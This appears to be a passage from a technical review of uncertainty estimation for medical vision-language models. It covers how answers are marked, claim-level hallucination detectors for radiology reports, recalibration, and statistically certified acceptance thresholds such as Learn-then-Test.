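In *Rethinking Correctness for Uncertainty Estimation in Clinical Prediction with Vision–Language Models*, Zhu, Liang and Zhu (2026) measured how much the choice of marking rule matters. Three open-weight models predicted first diagnoses within a year, the result of an emergency visit, and the conditions of intensive-care patients, choosing each time from a short list of labels. Only the emergency task included images (ECGs). Two reviewers marked 450 predictions by hand and agreed on 445 before any discussion. The study compared eight automatic marking rules with the reviewers' verdicts.

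Exact matching, which ignores case and punctuation but requires the same set of labels as the reference, made the fewest errors. It accepted none of the 221 wrong answers and rejected 4 of the 229 correct ones. A language-model judge accepted all the correct answers but also 16 wrong ones, all of them among the 30 answers that the reviewers had classed as invalid or uncertain. A gate should refer such answers to human review, but a probe trained on the judge's marks would learn to let them through.

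Exact matching did well partly because the answers came from a short list. In the earlier example, it would mark the correct answer "the cardiac silhouette is enlarged" wrong because the reference is "heart". The reviewers relied on the reference labels and did not check the records or images, so their audit can't show whether the references were right.

Zhu and colleagues then applied three of the rules to 23,254 predictions without changing the predictions or their uncertainty scores. The table gives the AUROC of two scores, both computed from the model's token outputs, for detecting errors on the intensive-care task. BEM is a small network trained to classify whether two answers are equivalent.

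| Marking rule | LogTokU | Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| BEM | 0.440 | 0.512 |
| Exact match | 0.582 | 0.543 |
| Language-model judge | 0.586 | 0.525 |

LogTokU moved by 0.146 depending on the rule. It beat Self-Certainty under two of the rules and lost to it under BEM.

Random marking mistakes would not normally do this. If a rule's mistakes have nothing to do with the score, the measured AUROC depends on the true one in a simple way:

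$$A_{\text{measured}} - 0.5 = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(A_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of answers marked correct that are actually wrong, and $\beta$ is the share of answers marked wrong that are actually correct. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.30$, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.73. Every score's AUROC shrinks toward 0.5 by the same factor, so the better score still ranks higher. A reversed ranking suggests that the marking errors depend on the score, for instance because the marking rule is less accurate on long answers and the score also varies with length. BEM is probably the rule at fault here, since the other two nearly agree, but nobody marked the full set by hand.

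### The radiologist's report as answer key

For written reports, the easiest reference to obtain is the report a radiologist wrote at the time. Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, compared such reports with radiologists' annotations of the same chest X-rays.

| Finding | Images with the finding whose report omits it | Reports without the finding whose image shows it |
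|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lung | 16 of 142 (11.3%) | 16 of 81 (19.8%) |
| Partly collapsed lung tissue | 21 of 55 (38.2%) | 21 of 213 (9.9%) |
| Enlarged heart | 14 of 32 (43.8%) | 14 of 195 (7.2%) |

An AI system that correctly reported fluid in all 142 patients would have 16 of those claims marked as errors. A system that left fluid out of all 81 reports in the second column would get full marks while missing 16 cases.

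Most of these omissions are probably deliberate. Kobayashi and colleagues note that when doctors request an intensive-care image to check the position of a tube, a mildly enlarged heart may not seem worth writing down. In *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025) add that a radiologist may write "congestive heart failure" and leave out the signs that usually go with it.

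Radiologists also hedge. In the collection that Rabaey and colleagues used, about 2,000 of roughly 14,000 findings came with phrases such as "may" or "cannot be excluded", and a yes/no label has to count each of these as present or absent. They instead give each hedged finding a probability, based on a ranking of phrases by how certain they sound. On average, six clinicians agreed with the ranking on 78% of the pairs they judged. The cross-entropy loss used for probes also works with fractional labels, so a developer could train on these probabilities directly.

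In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists judged reports against the images. They found 30 of 97 original reports unacceptable. They also judged 970 reports by the larger MedGemma model, ten for each study (one patient's examination), and found 39.4% acceptable.

The paper then compared 14 automatic measures with these verdicts. One used CheXbert, a program that reduces a report to labels for a fixed list of conditions. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), which develops a method for withholding unreliable reports, defines errors by comparing CheXbert labels with the original report. Kontogeorgis and colleagues found no positive correlation between CheXbert agreement and the radiologists' verdicts (−0.126, 95% interval −0.339 to 0.093). GREEN, the automatic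 grader from the previous section, had the highest correlation, at 0.700.

Even that correlation is weaker support than it looks, because it is between averages over the ten reports for each study. It shows that GREEN can identify which patients' reports tend to be bad. GREEN could be less accurate on individual reports, and a probe needs a correct mark for each one.

The cutoff is another problem. Requiring every CheXbert label to match left too few acceptable reports to work with, so Kontogeorgis and colleagues accepted any report with an F1 score (a measure of overlap between the two sets of positive labels) of at least 0.4. Any statistical guarantee based on such a cutoff holds only for that definition of an acceptable report.

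Automatic scoring can be good enough if someone checks it. *HalluCXR* (2026) combined keyword detection with a language-model judge to identify invented and omitted findings, and the combined method's labels agreed closely with 250 human annotations (a kappa of 0.870, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But good overall agreement doesn't rule out poor performance in one category. The judge in the study by Zhu and colleagues also agreed well with the reviewers overall, but it accepted more than half of the invalid or uncertain answers.

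Grading answers against patient outcomes avoids relying on a reference report that may be wrong. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, graded seven AI systems on 32 difficult cases, mostly orthopaedic, against what later happened to each patient, including what surgeons found when they operated. Of the 224 answers, 47 passed. All seven systems missed the same hidden second fracture on one hip X-ray, so agreement between models doesn't prove that an answer is right. The physicians chose these cases because they expected AI systems to fail on them, so the pass rate doesn't apply to routine work.

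Outcomes are also missing for most of the cases a gate would accept. Patients with normal X-rays don't have surgery that could confirm the reading, and a patient whose nodule was missed may go to a different hospital years later.

A reasonable compromise is to train the probe on cheap automatic marks and have specialists read the images for the cases that set and test the threshold. The specialists should read each image before seeing the AI's answer or confidence score, because either could influence their reading.

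### Scoring one claim at a time

*Reverse Probing* (2026) argues that unsupported content in clinical summaries is sparse, so a detector has to locate uncertainty in particular words instead of averaging it over the whole text. Hardy, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *ReXTrust*, did this for chest X-ray reports by a VLM called MedVersa. The method works as follows:

1. The software splits the report into single claims. "No evidence of pneumonia, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" becomes three.
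2. For every token in a claim, the detector takes the hidden state at layer 16, which holds 4,096 numbers. It reduces this to 1,024 and adds a code for the token's position.
3. A self-attention layer lets each token's vector draw on the others, so the vector for "pneumothorax" can reflect a "no" or a "right" earlier in the claim.
4. The detector averages the vectors and converts the result into a risk between 0 and 1.

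Leaving out some intermediate layers, the last two steps for a claim of $T$ tokens are:

$$r = \sigma\Bigl(w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} a_{tu}\,v_u + b\Bigr)$$

Here $v_u$ is the vector for token $u$, $a_{tu}$ is the attention weight from token $t$ to token $u$, and $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in a logistic probe. The attention weights and the final weights $w$ and $b$ come from training.

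GPT-4o labeled each claim by comparing it with the original radiologist's report. Claims that the report supported only partly or not at all counted as hallucinations, so a true claim counted as an error if the radiologist had left it out. The training data came from 231 patients (1,923 studies) and the test data from 58 others (424 studies), all in MIMIC-CXR, one hospital's archive.

| Method | AUROC |
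|---|---|
| ReXTrust | 0.875 |
| ReXTrust without self-attention | 0.868 |
| RadFlag | 0.800 |
| Token entropy | 0.736 |

*RadFlag* (2024) has the model write more reports at a higher temperature, which makes its word choice more random, and flags claims in the original report that the new ones don't support. It doesn't need access to the model's internals. The method using hidden states scored 0.075 higher in a single run and kept nearly all of that advantage without self-attention. Simple probes likewise compared well with elaborate ones in the previous section.

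ReXTrust's results were much less even across individual findings. Hardy and colleagues examined only claims with confident scores, meaning those in the top or bottom quarter, and report a version of F1 that equals accuracy for a two-way decision. The detector was right on 91% of claims about pneumonia and 84% about fluid around the lung, but only 62% about pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and 57.5% about tubes, with an interval from 40% to 72.5% for tubes. A gate would accept the claims confidently scored as low-risk, so errors among them would not go to a reviewer.

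Thomas, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports*, retrained ReXTrust on reports by another model, MAIRA-2. It reached an AUROC of 0.819 and was 87% accurate on sentences about pneumothorax, so the earlier weakness may not be built into the method. When they applied it without retraining to reports by a third model, CheXagent-8B, its AUROC was 0.411, worse than chance, and at its default cutoff it classified every sentence as correct. There is no reason to expect the hidden states of two different networks to correspond, so a hospital that changes its report generator has to retrain the detector.

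The paper's own verifier is a small language model that checks each sentence using only the text of the report and the clinical request. Without the image or the hidden states, it still scored 0.834 on the MAIRA-2 reports. The larger version scored 0.841 on those reports and 0.754 on CheXagent-8B without retraining. Such detectors may therefore rely in good part on which kinds of sentence tend to be wrong, which helps little when a plausible sentence is false for a particular patient.

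In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, Lawal, Oli and colleagues (2026) retrained ReXTrust separately for five VLMs answering questions about endoscopy images. ReXTrust's AUROC ranged from 0.799 to 0.930, and RadFlag's from 0.370 to 0.547. Like semantic entropy, RadFlag fails when a model repeats the same mistake. For one image of the cecum, the first part of the large bowel, a model answered "colon" in eight of ten samples.

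ReXTrust's high figures probably overstate how well it detects errors. Each image came with 12 structured questions in both training and testing, so the detector could score well partly by learning which questions the model usually gets wrong. The labels came from GREEN, whose reliability outside radiology is doubtful. Neither follow-up study trained the detector on one hospital's data and tested it on another's.

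### From claims to a whole report

To accept or refer a whole report, the gate has to combine the risks of its claims. If claim $i$ has risk $r_i$ and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is:

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-r_i)$$

If a report has eight findings, each with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that it contains at least one error is $1 - 0.95^8 = 0.337$, or about one in three. Keeping the whole report's risk at 5% would require an error rate of about 0.64% per finding. In practice errors probably cluster, since one badly exposed image can cause errors in several findings. The report's risk would be 5% if the errors always occurred together and 40% if they never did. A hospital can estimate its actual risk by counting how many of its labelled reports contain any error.

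The formula also needs real probabilities, and the raw scores of these detectors aren't that. Hardy and colleagues drew training examples so that hallucinated and correct claims appeared about equally often, and Thomas and colleagues cut their data to a similar balance. A detector trained this way overstates the risk wherever errors are rarer. If a score $s$ is calibrated on the balanced data and a share $\pi$ of claims is wrong in practice, the corrected risk $r$ follows from:

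$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When 10% of claims are wrong in practice, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a 2.7% risk of error. For a report with eight such claims, the chance of at least one error would be 83% based on the raw scores and about 20% based on the corrected ones.

Thomas and colleagues tried three ways of turning sentence scores into a report score: the minimum, the mean and the geometric mean. The table compares these three and the plain product on two invented reports. The scores here are probabilities of being correct.

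| Method | Seven claims at 0.99, one at 0.30 | Eight claims at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.28 | 0.43 |

The mean doesn't distinguish the two reports, although the first contains a claim that is probably false. The geometric mean separates them slightly better, but it adjusts for the number of claims, so a report with twenty claims looks no riskier than one with four.

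In the study, the two averages worked best. Discarding the 10% of reports with the lowest mean raised the CheXbert score of the rest from 0.329 to 0.344. This gain is small, and CheXbert scores did not track radiologists' verdicts in the study by Kontogeorgis and colleagues. For reports that nobody will review, the minimum or the product makes more sense, because one wrong claim can harm the patient.

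Some methods delete doubtful claims and keep the rest of the report. *RadFlag* proposes this, and *IntroConformal* (2026) does it for VLM answers with a statistical limit on the share of remaining claims that are wrong. The limit doesn't penalise lost information, so an answer with every claim deleted counts as having no errors. If every claim in a report is true, deleting a doubtful "right pneumothorax" leaves the share of wrong claims at zero, but the patient is worse off.

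### Findings the model never wrote

All of these scores apply only to text that the model wrote. If a report omits a pneumothorax, there are no tokens or hidden states to score for it, and the omission adds nothing to $R$. A report that makes three true statements but omits a pneumothorax could therefore get a risk near zero.

Unlike a silent omission, an explicit denial such as "no pneumothorax" is a claim that a detector can score. A hospital could therefore have the model answer for every item on a fixed list of findings, which turns silent omissions into denials. The yes/no scores from the previous section are quick enough for this. But the same model answers the questions, so it may miss the same findings again.

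A model's hidden states may hold information that its report leaves out. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect 18 abnormalities from the hidden states of a model that writes reports on chest CT scans. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.848, against 0.739 for the finished reports. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because a yes-or-no report can't rank cases as finely as a probability can. But the probes also had a better F1 at the best threshold for each abnormality, which suggests that the reports left out findings the model had partly detected.

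The developer could train one such probe per important finding and send a report to human review if it omits any finding that its probe rates as likely. This still needs only one run of the model. Specialists would have to reread the images to provide the training labels, because probes trained on labels from the original reports would learn to repeat the radiologists' omissions. Liang and colleagues used their probes to improve the reports and did not test them for routing.

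A separate image classifier could catch findings that the report generator missed. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a small language model to flag disagreements between a report's text and a classifier's scores for nine findings. The model classified 98.5% of report–score pairs correctly, compared with 80.5% for a program using keyword rules. The two performed about equally well on omissions, so simple rules may be enough to detect those.

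However, the test paired reports with scores from other patients and counted any disagreement as an error, even if the classifier was wrong. The test shows that the checker can read a report accurately, but the number of real omissions it would catch depends on the classifier.

Asking a language model whether anything is missing doesn't work well. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using notes from medical consultations and giving the judge the full transcript for comparison. They gave each judge a flawed note and an intact copy and measured how often it scored the flawed one lower, with 0.5 as chance. Across eight judge designs, the rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission.

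Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Even with the source available as text, the best version caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it raised false alarms on 6.2% of the intact ones. Images are harder because there is no transcript to list facts from, so someone has to write the checklist in advance, and the gate will miss any finding that isn't on it.

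### Weighting errors by harm

Counting errors treats a misplaced comment on old bone changes like a missed pneumothorax. A gate can use expected harm instead:

$$H = \sum_i w_i r_i + \sum_k v_k m_k$$

In the first sum, $r_i$ is the risk that claim $i$ in the report is wrong, and $w_i$ is the harm if it is. In the second, $m_k$ is the probability that finding $k$ on the checklist is present but missing from the report, and $v_k$ is the harm of missing it. Expected harms can be added whether or not the errors are independent, which avoids one difficulty with the formula for $R$. If the bone changes have a weight of 1 and pneumothorax has a weight of 50, a 20% risk of error on the bone changes adds 0.2 to the expected harm, and a 2% risk on "no pneumothorax" adds 1.0.

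Choosing the weights is the hard part. Kontogeorgis and colleagues used the simplest scheme, in which the radiologists marked each of 12 categories as relevant or irrelevant, and only errors in relevant categories made a report unacceptable. Hardy and colleagues had GPT-4o sort claims by urgency. They graded a claim that a finding was absent by how urgent the finding would be if it were present, so "no pneumothorax" counted as an emergency claim. GPT-4o erred toward treating serious claims as minor. A clinician who checked 60 of its grades moved 8 of the 30 lower-tier claims up into the clinically significant tiers and moved none of the other 30 down.

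Written criteria seem to make grading more consistent. Fox and colleagues report that two language models grading the importance of facts without a rubric barely agreed, with a kappa of 0.177. Two models with a written rubric reached 0.662, although the two comparisons used different models and facts. Two clinicians, each grading different material, matched the rubric-based grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away.

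Multiplying an unreliable risk estimate by a weight of 50 still gives an unreliable total. ReXTrust's AUROC was higher on clinically significant claims (0.896) than on all claims together, but pneumothorax was among its weakest findings. A hospital should therefore measure the error rate for each urgent finding separately before it uses a combined score to decide that nobody needs to read the report.

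## Setting the acceptance threshold with local labels

Once specialists have labeled a set of local cases, a hospital can use the labels to correct the confidence scores, choose the threshold, or both. Correcting the scores is easier and takes fewer cases, and many papers do only that. But it usually doesn't help the gate separate right outputs from wrong ones.

### Recalibrating the scores

Recalibration replaces each score with one that is closer to the observed accuracy. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, to the labelled cases by minimising the same cross-entropy as a probe:

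$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

Temperature scaling fits only one number, $T$. It divides the model's logits by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, and a $T$ above 1 makes an overconfident model less confident.

Platt scaling keeps outputs in the same order as long as $a$ is positive. Suppose $s$ is the log-odds of the original confidence, $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is −0.5. A confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.858, and 0.90 becomes 0.645. The new numbers may be much closer to the truth, but accepting outputs with new scores at or above 0.645 lets through exactly the same outputs as accepting those with original scores at or above 0.90.

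Temperature scaling also preserves the confidence ranking of outputs on yes/no questions, but it can change the ranking when there are more than two options. Suppose one answer has a probability of 0.88, with eleven alternatives sharing the rest equally, and another is tied at 0.5 with a single alternative. At $T=2$, the first falls to 0.45 and the second stays at 0.5, so the second now ranks higher. The new ranking is not necessarily better.

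Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested recalibration on eight general-purpose VLMs and three sets of questions about medical images. They took confidence either from agreement among 20 sampled answers or from a number the model wrote. By the sampling measure, all eight models were overconfident, by 19 to 34 percentage points, and larger models were no better calibrated than small ones. For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Platt scaling cut the ECE of the written confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open-ended ones. The AUROC did not move. These are the figures for written confidence on open-ended questions:

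| Model | AUROC before | After Platt scaling | With a hallucination score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.710 | 0.710 | 0.771 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.614 | 0.614 | 0.742 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.603 | 0.603 | 0.703 |

The last column comes from giving the Platt formula a second input, $h$:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ac+bh+d)}}$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $h$ is VASE, which compares sampled answers on the original image with those on a distorted copy. Two answers with equal confidence can now get different scores, so the ranking can improve. Averaged over all eight models, AUROC rose by 5.3 points overall and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions.

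VASE takes 20 extra generations per question, which rules it out for a single-pass gate. It also helped inconsistently on closed questions, where Byun and colleagues got better results by replacing it with the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits, which one pass provides. The replacement raised AUROC by a further 0.150 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.063 for InternVL3-8B. Fitting these formulas took only 100 to 200 labelled examples before the results levelled off, but setting a trustworthy threshold takes more examples.

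### Why a threshold that looks safe can fail

The obvious way to set a threshold is to sort the labelled cases by score and lower the threshold as far as possible while the error rate among accepted cases stays within the tolerance. Statisticians call this a plug-in threshold. The measured error at this threshold is just under the limit, so the true error may easily be just over it.

Trying many thresholds makes this worse, because the hospital may select one whose measured error rate is low only by chance. Suppose the tolerance is 5%, and a candidate threshold with a true error rate of 10% accepts 30 labelled cases. There is an 18% chance that at most one of the 30 is wrong, which would put the measured rate at 3.3% or less. If the hospital tried ten such candidates on separate sets of cases, the chance that at least one would appear to meet the tolerance is 87%. Real candidates share most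 of their cases, which lowers that chance but doesn't eliminate the problem.

*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) uses a plug-in threshold but presents it as a guarantee. Shrestha and Kim had GPT-4.1 and Llama-4-Maverick extract clinical terms from chest X-ray reports, scored each term by its token probabilities, and set thresholds on half the data to keep errors among accepted terms at or below 10%. On the other half, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted terms and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) reports a larger overshoot on medical exam questions, where an uncorrected threshold with a 10% target let through 15.7% errors.

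### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a procedure for choosing a threshold that allows for both problems. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, set out a version for language models, which works as follows:

1. Before looking at the marks, the hospital chooses a tolerance $\tau$ for selective risk, an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the certificate is wrong (usually 5%), and a list of $K$ candidate thresholds.
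2. For each candidate, it counts the labelled cases the gate would accept, $n$, and the wrong ones among them, $k$.
3. It computes an upper bound $U$ on the true error rate at that candidate, with confidence $1-\delta/K$.
4. Among the candidates with $U \le \tau$, it picks the one that accepts the most. If no candidate passes, there is no certified threshold and every output goes to a person.

The usual choice for step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound. It is the error rate at which seeing $k$ or fewer errors among $n$ cases would have a probability of only $\delta/K$:

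$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i} = \frac{\delta}{K}$$

Each bound fails with a probability of at most $\delta/K$, so the chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails is at most $\delta$. With probability $1-\delta$ they all hold together, and the hospital can then pick whichever passing candidate it likes:

$$\Pr\bigl[\text{selective risk at the chosen threshold} \le \tau\bigr] \ge 1-\delta$$

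This probability refers to the random sampling of the labelled cases. If many hospitals followed the procedure with $\delta$ at 5%, at most about one in twenty would get a threshold that fails to meet its tolerance.

A poor score doesn't invalidate the certificate. It only lowers the coverage, often to zero.

The division by $K$ is easy to omit. Dong and Shinnou include it in their equations and proof, but the algorithm in the same paper leaves it out and tries every observed score as a threshold. *IntroConformal* illustrates the correction's effect. Its bounds guarantee a risk of at most 10% when each is tested separately, but at most 17% when all of them must hold together.

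### How many cases it takes

The arithmetic is simplest when the accepted cases contain no errors. The sum then reduces to $(1-U)^n = \delta/K$, so the smallest number of accepted cases that can certify a tolerance $\tau$ is:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(\delta/K)}{\ln(1-\tau)}$$

| Tolerance | Accepted cases needed, one threshold | Accepted cases needed, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
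| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

These are minimum numbers of accepted cases, and the hospital has to label the referred cases too. If the gate accepts 30% of outputs, the hospital must label about 500 outputs to get 149 accepted cases. One error among the accepted cases raises the minimum from 149 to 196.

A shorter list of candidates reduces the number of cases needed; ten candidates need 104 cases at a 5% tolerance. Another option is to test the candidates in a fixed order, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first failure. Each test can then use the full 5% significance level, but the procedure stops at the first test if the strictest candidate accepts too few cases to pass.

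The choice of bound matters as well. The Hoeffding bound is easier to compute:

$$U = \frac{k}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

When a single threshold is tested and 59 cases contain no errors, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 16% on the error rate, while the Clopper–Pearson method gives 5%. Hoeffding's inequality would require 600 error-free cases to reach 5%.

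### Related guarantees that promise less

Conformal risk control is a close relative that limits an average loss. If $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on case $i$ at setting $\lambda$, with higher settings being stricter, and $B$ is the largest possible loss, then *Statistical Management of the False Discovery Rate in Medical Instance Segmentation* (2025) gives a rule that amounts to choosing the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies:

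$$\frac{B + L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda)}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

For a gate, the loss could be 1 when it accepts a wrong output and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 labelled cases and a limit $\alpha$ of 2%, the rule allows 19 accepted errors. The rule needs no correction for trying many settings, because making the gate stricter never increases this loss.

This guarantee is weaker because the limit holds only on average over all the labelled sets a hospital might have drawn, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that exceeds it. The limit also applies to accepted errors as a share of all outputs. If the gate accepts only a fifth of outputs, 2% of all outputs is 10% of the accepted ones. The rule doesn't fit selective risk, which can rise when a stricter gate drops mostly correct outputs. The method suits other limits better. *Hybrid Decision Making via Conformal VLM-generated Guidance* (2026),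 for example, uses it to limit missed findings when a VLM drafts arguments about a chest X-ray for a human reader.

In *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026), language models answer each medical exam question with a prediction set, a group of options built to include the right answer at least 90% of the time. That rate is for all sets together, so sets with a single option, the ones that look ready to accept, can be wrong more than 10% of the time. For example, if half the sets hold one option and 15% of those are wrong, while the other half miss the right answer 5% of the time, the overall rate is still 90%.

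### What local labels can certify

*Adapt or Calibrate?* by Khanmohammadi and colleagues is the most direct test of this on medical images. It tests five general-purpose VLMs on three collections of questions: SLAKE (2,094 questions on X-ray, CT and MRI images), GMAI-MMBench (21,748 multiple-choice questions from across medicine) and PATH-VQA (6,111 questions on pathology). On average, the models answered 60.9%, 47.2% and 39.5% of the questions correctly, respectively. Half of each collection served as the hospital's labelled cases and the other half as the test set.

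The study compared nine confidence scores. Two came from token probabilities (the answer's average probability and the mean entropy), and three required extra queries to the model: P(True), self-probing and a version that asks each question in eleven wordings. The other four were probes: SAPLMA, InternalInspector, BICR and CCPS, which measures how the model's internal states respond to small disturbances. Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the probes on 20,000 questions about everyday pictures, because a hospital without medical labels would have to start from similar data. They then ran Learn-then-Test with 100 candidates and $\delta$ set to 5%.

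Without any local labels, a hospital might accept every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 and hope for an error rate below 20%. For two of the probes, BICR and InternalInspector, the error rate exceeded that limit in 12 of the 28 combinations of probe, model and question set where the rule accepted any answers. In the worst case, 72.3% of the accepted answers were wrong.

When all the labelled cases were used to set a threshold and the five models' results were pooled, the best score certified 11.5% of SLAKE answers and 7.1% of GMAI-MMBench answers at a 20% tolerance. No score certified any PATH-VQA answers. Token probabilities certified more answers than the trained probes on both SLAKE and GMAI-MMBench, which is a little surprising because Asadi and colleagues found average token probability no better than chance across their medical models. On SLAKE, InternalInspector had the lowest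 calibration error (3.1%) among the scores that are probabilities, but it certified only 7.6% of answers.

The hospital can also use some of its labels to train a new probe, but it can't set the threshold on the same cases, because the probe has already been fitted to their labels and would perform better on them than on new cases. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore split the labels in half. The table gives pooled certified coverage at a 20% tolerance, using the largest number of labels tested on each set.

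| Use of the labels | SLAKE (1,000 labels) | GMAI-MMBench (2,500) | PATH-VQA (2,500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the threshold, BICR | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0% |
| All on the threshold, token entropy | 11.3% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Half on Platt scaling, BICR | 15.0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Half on a new InternalInspector probe | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| Half on a new BICR probe | 37.6% | 9.3% | 11.4% |

Platt scaling can't change the ranking of a single model's scores, but it raised coverage on SLAKE because each of the five models had its own map. The maps put the scores on a common scale, which changed how answers from different models ranked against each other. Although the study didn't test it, a hospital with one model might get a similar benefit from a separate map for each finding, or for "yes" and "no" answers, if the same score corresponds to different accuracy in each group.

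Much of InternalInspector's disadvantage came from its complex network. With a simple neural probe using the same internal states, it certified 35.3% on SLAKE, close to BICR's result.

With 250 labels or fewer, no pooled threshold passed on any of the three sets. With 500 labels on SLAKE, the new BICR probe passed in only two of five random draws of the labels, and coverage averaged 9.8%. Using a quarter of the labels for the probe and three quarters for the threshold raised the passes to four of five draws and average coverage to 14.5%.

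### Results for a single model

A pooled threshold has to serve five models whose accuracy runs from 31% to 72%. A hospital would normally run one, so the per-model results are the more useful ones. These are for SLAKE with 1,000 labels, again at a 20% tolerance:

| Model | Accuracy | BICR, threshold only | BICR, new probe | InternalInspector, threshold only | InternalInspector, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
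| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% | 54.2% | 60.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% | 49.6% | 35.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 5.6% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Model accuracy explains much of this. When a model is wrong half the time, only an exceptionally good confidence score can select a group of answers with an error rate below 20%, and no score here did so for LLaVA-NeXT.

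Sometimes it is better to keep the old probe and use all the labels to set the threshold. Gemma did better this way with the InternalInspector probe and 1,000 labels. With 500 labels, 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers were certified using the old BICR probe and 5.1% using a new one, because splitting the labels left only 250 to certify the threshold. A hospital with few labels should probably keep its existing score if it already works reasonably well. If it tries both approaches on the same labels and keeps the better certificate, it needs a further correction because it made that choice after seeing the results.

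The certified thresholds kept the error rate on the test questions within the limit in all but one case. Across all budgets, draws and models, plug-in thresholds exceeded the 20% limit in 409 of 778 cases, or about half. Certified thresholds exceeded it in 1 of 210, where the error rate was 20.3%. At a 10% limit, the counts were 350 of 514 for plug-in thresholds and 0 of 34 for certified ones. Many of these cases share labels and test questions, so they aren't independent trials, but that overlap can't explain so large a difference.

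Thresholds rarely met stricter tolerances. At 10%, no pooled threshold passed in the main comparisons. Thresholds for a few single models did, mostly on SLAKE, where InternVL3.5-14B reached 26.9% coverage with a new probe (though not in every draw) and Qwen3-VL-8B reached 21.6% with a threshold alone. At 5%, none of the 462 combinations passed. The study used a slightly more cautious bound than Clopper–Pearson, which needs at least 168 accepted answers without an error. That is about a third of the 500 labels left after training a probe on SLAKE. GMAI-MMBench had far more labels, so errors among even the most confident answers must have been the obstacle there.

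### Counting questions, images or patients

The bounds assume that the labelled cases are independent. In the pooled results, five models answered every question, and they often fail on the same ones. For the original BICR probe, treating all five answers as independent would have certified 26.9% of SLAKE answers, compared with 6.0% when each question was counted once. On the test questions, the threshold from the first method had an average error rate per question of 20.9%, which was above the limit, and the threshold from the second had 9.1%.

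SLAKE also has between 11 and 12 questions per image, and the study split questions at random, so every test image had already appeared among the labelled cases. The certificates therefore cover new questions about images already in the labelled set. To cover new images, the analysis has to treat each image as one unit, and SLAKE has only 180 images. When analysed by image, no score trained on everyday pictures certified anything in the pooled results, but the new BICR probe still certified 30.6%, down from 37.6%.

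In hospital data, the natural independent unit is usually the patient. Someone in intensive care may have a chest X-ray every day, and a model that misreads an old scar on the first one may misread it on the next ten. A thousand X-rays from 200 patients can therefore provide much less information about the model's error rate than a thousand from different people. Errors in claims within the same report can also be related, so those claims shouldn't be assumed to be independent either.

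### What the certificate leaves open

All of these certificates depend on how the answers were marked. *Adapt or Calibrate?* used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to mark them. No clinician checked the marks, but they agreed with those of one of the study's authors on 96.5% of 200 free-text answers. Nearly all the disagreements were answers that the model rejected and the author accepted, so the marks lean strict and the certified coverage may be slightly too low.

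Automatic labels may still sometimes be good enough for setting a threshold. *CARE* (2026), which adds a conformal safety layer to medical summaries, reports that its thresholds largely carry over to hallucinations as clinicians define them. But this needs checking for each kind of output, because CheXbert labels poorly matched radiologists' verdicts on chest X-ray reports.

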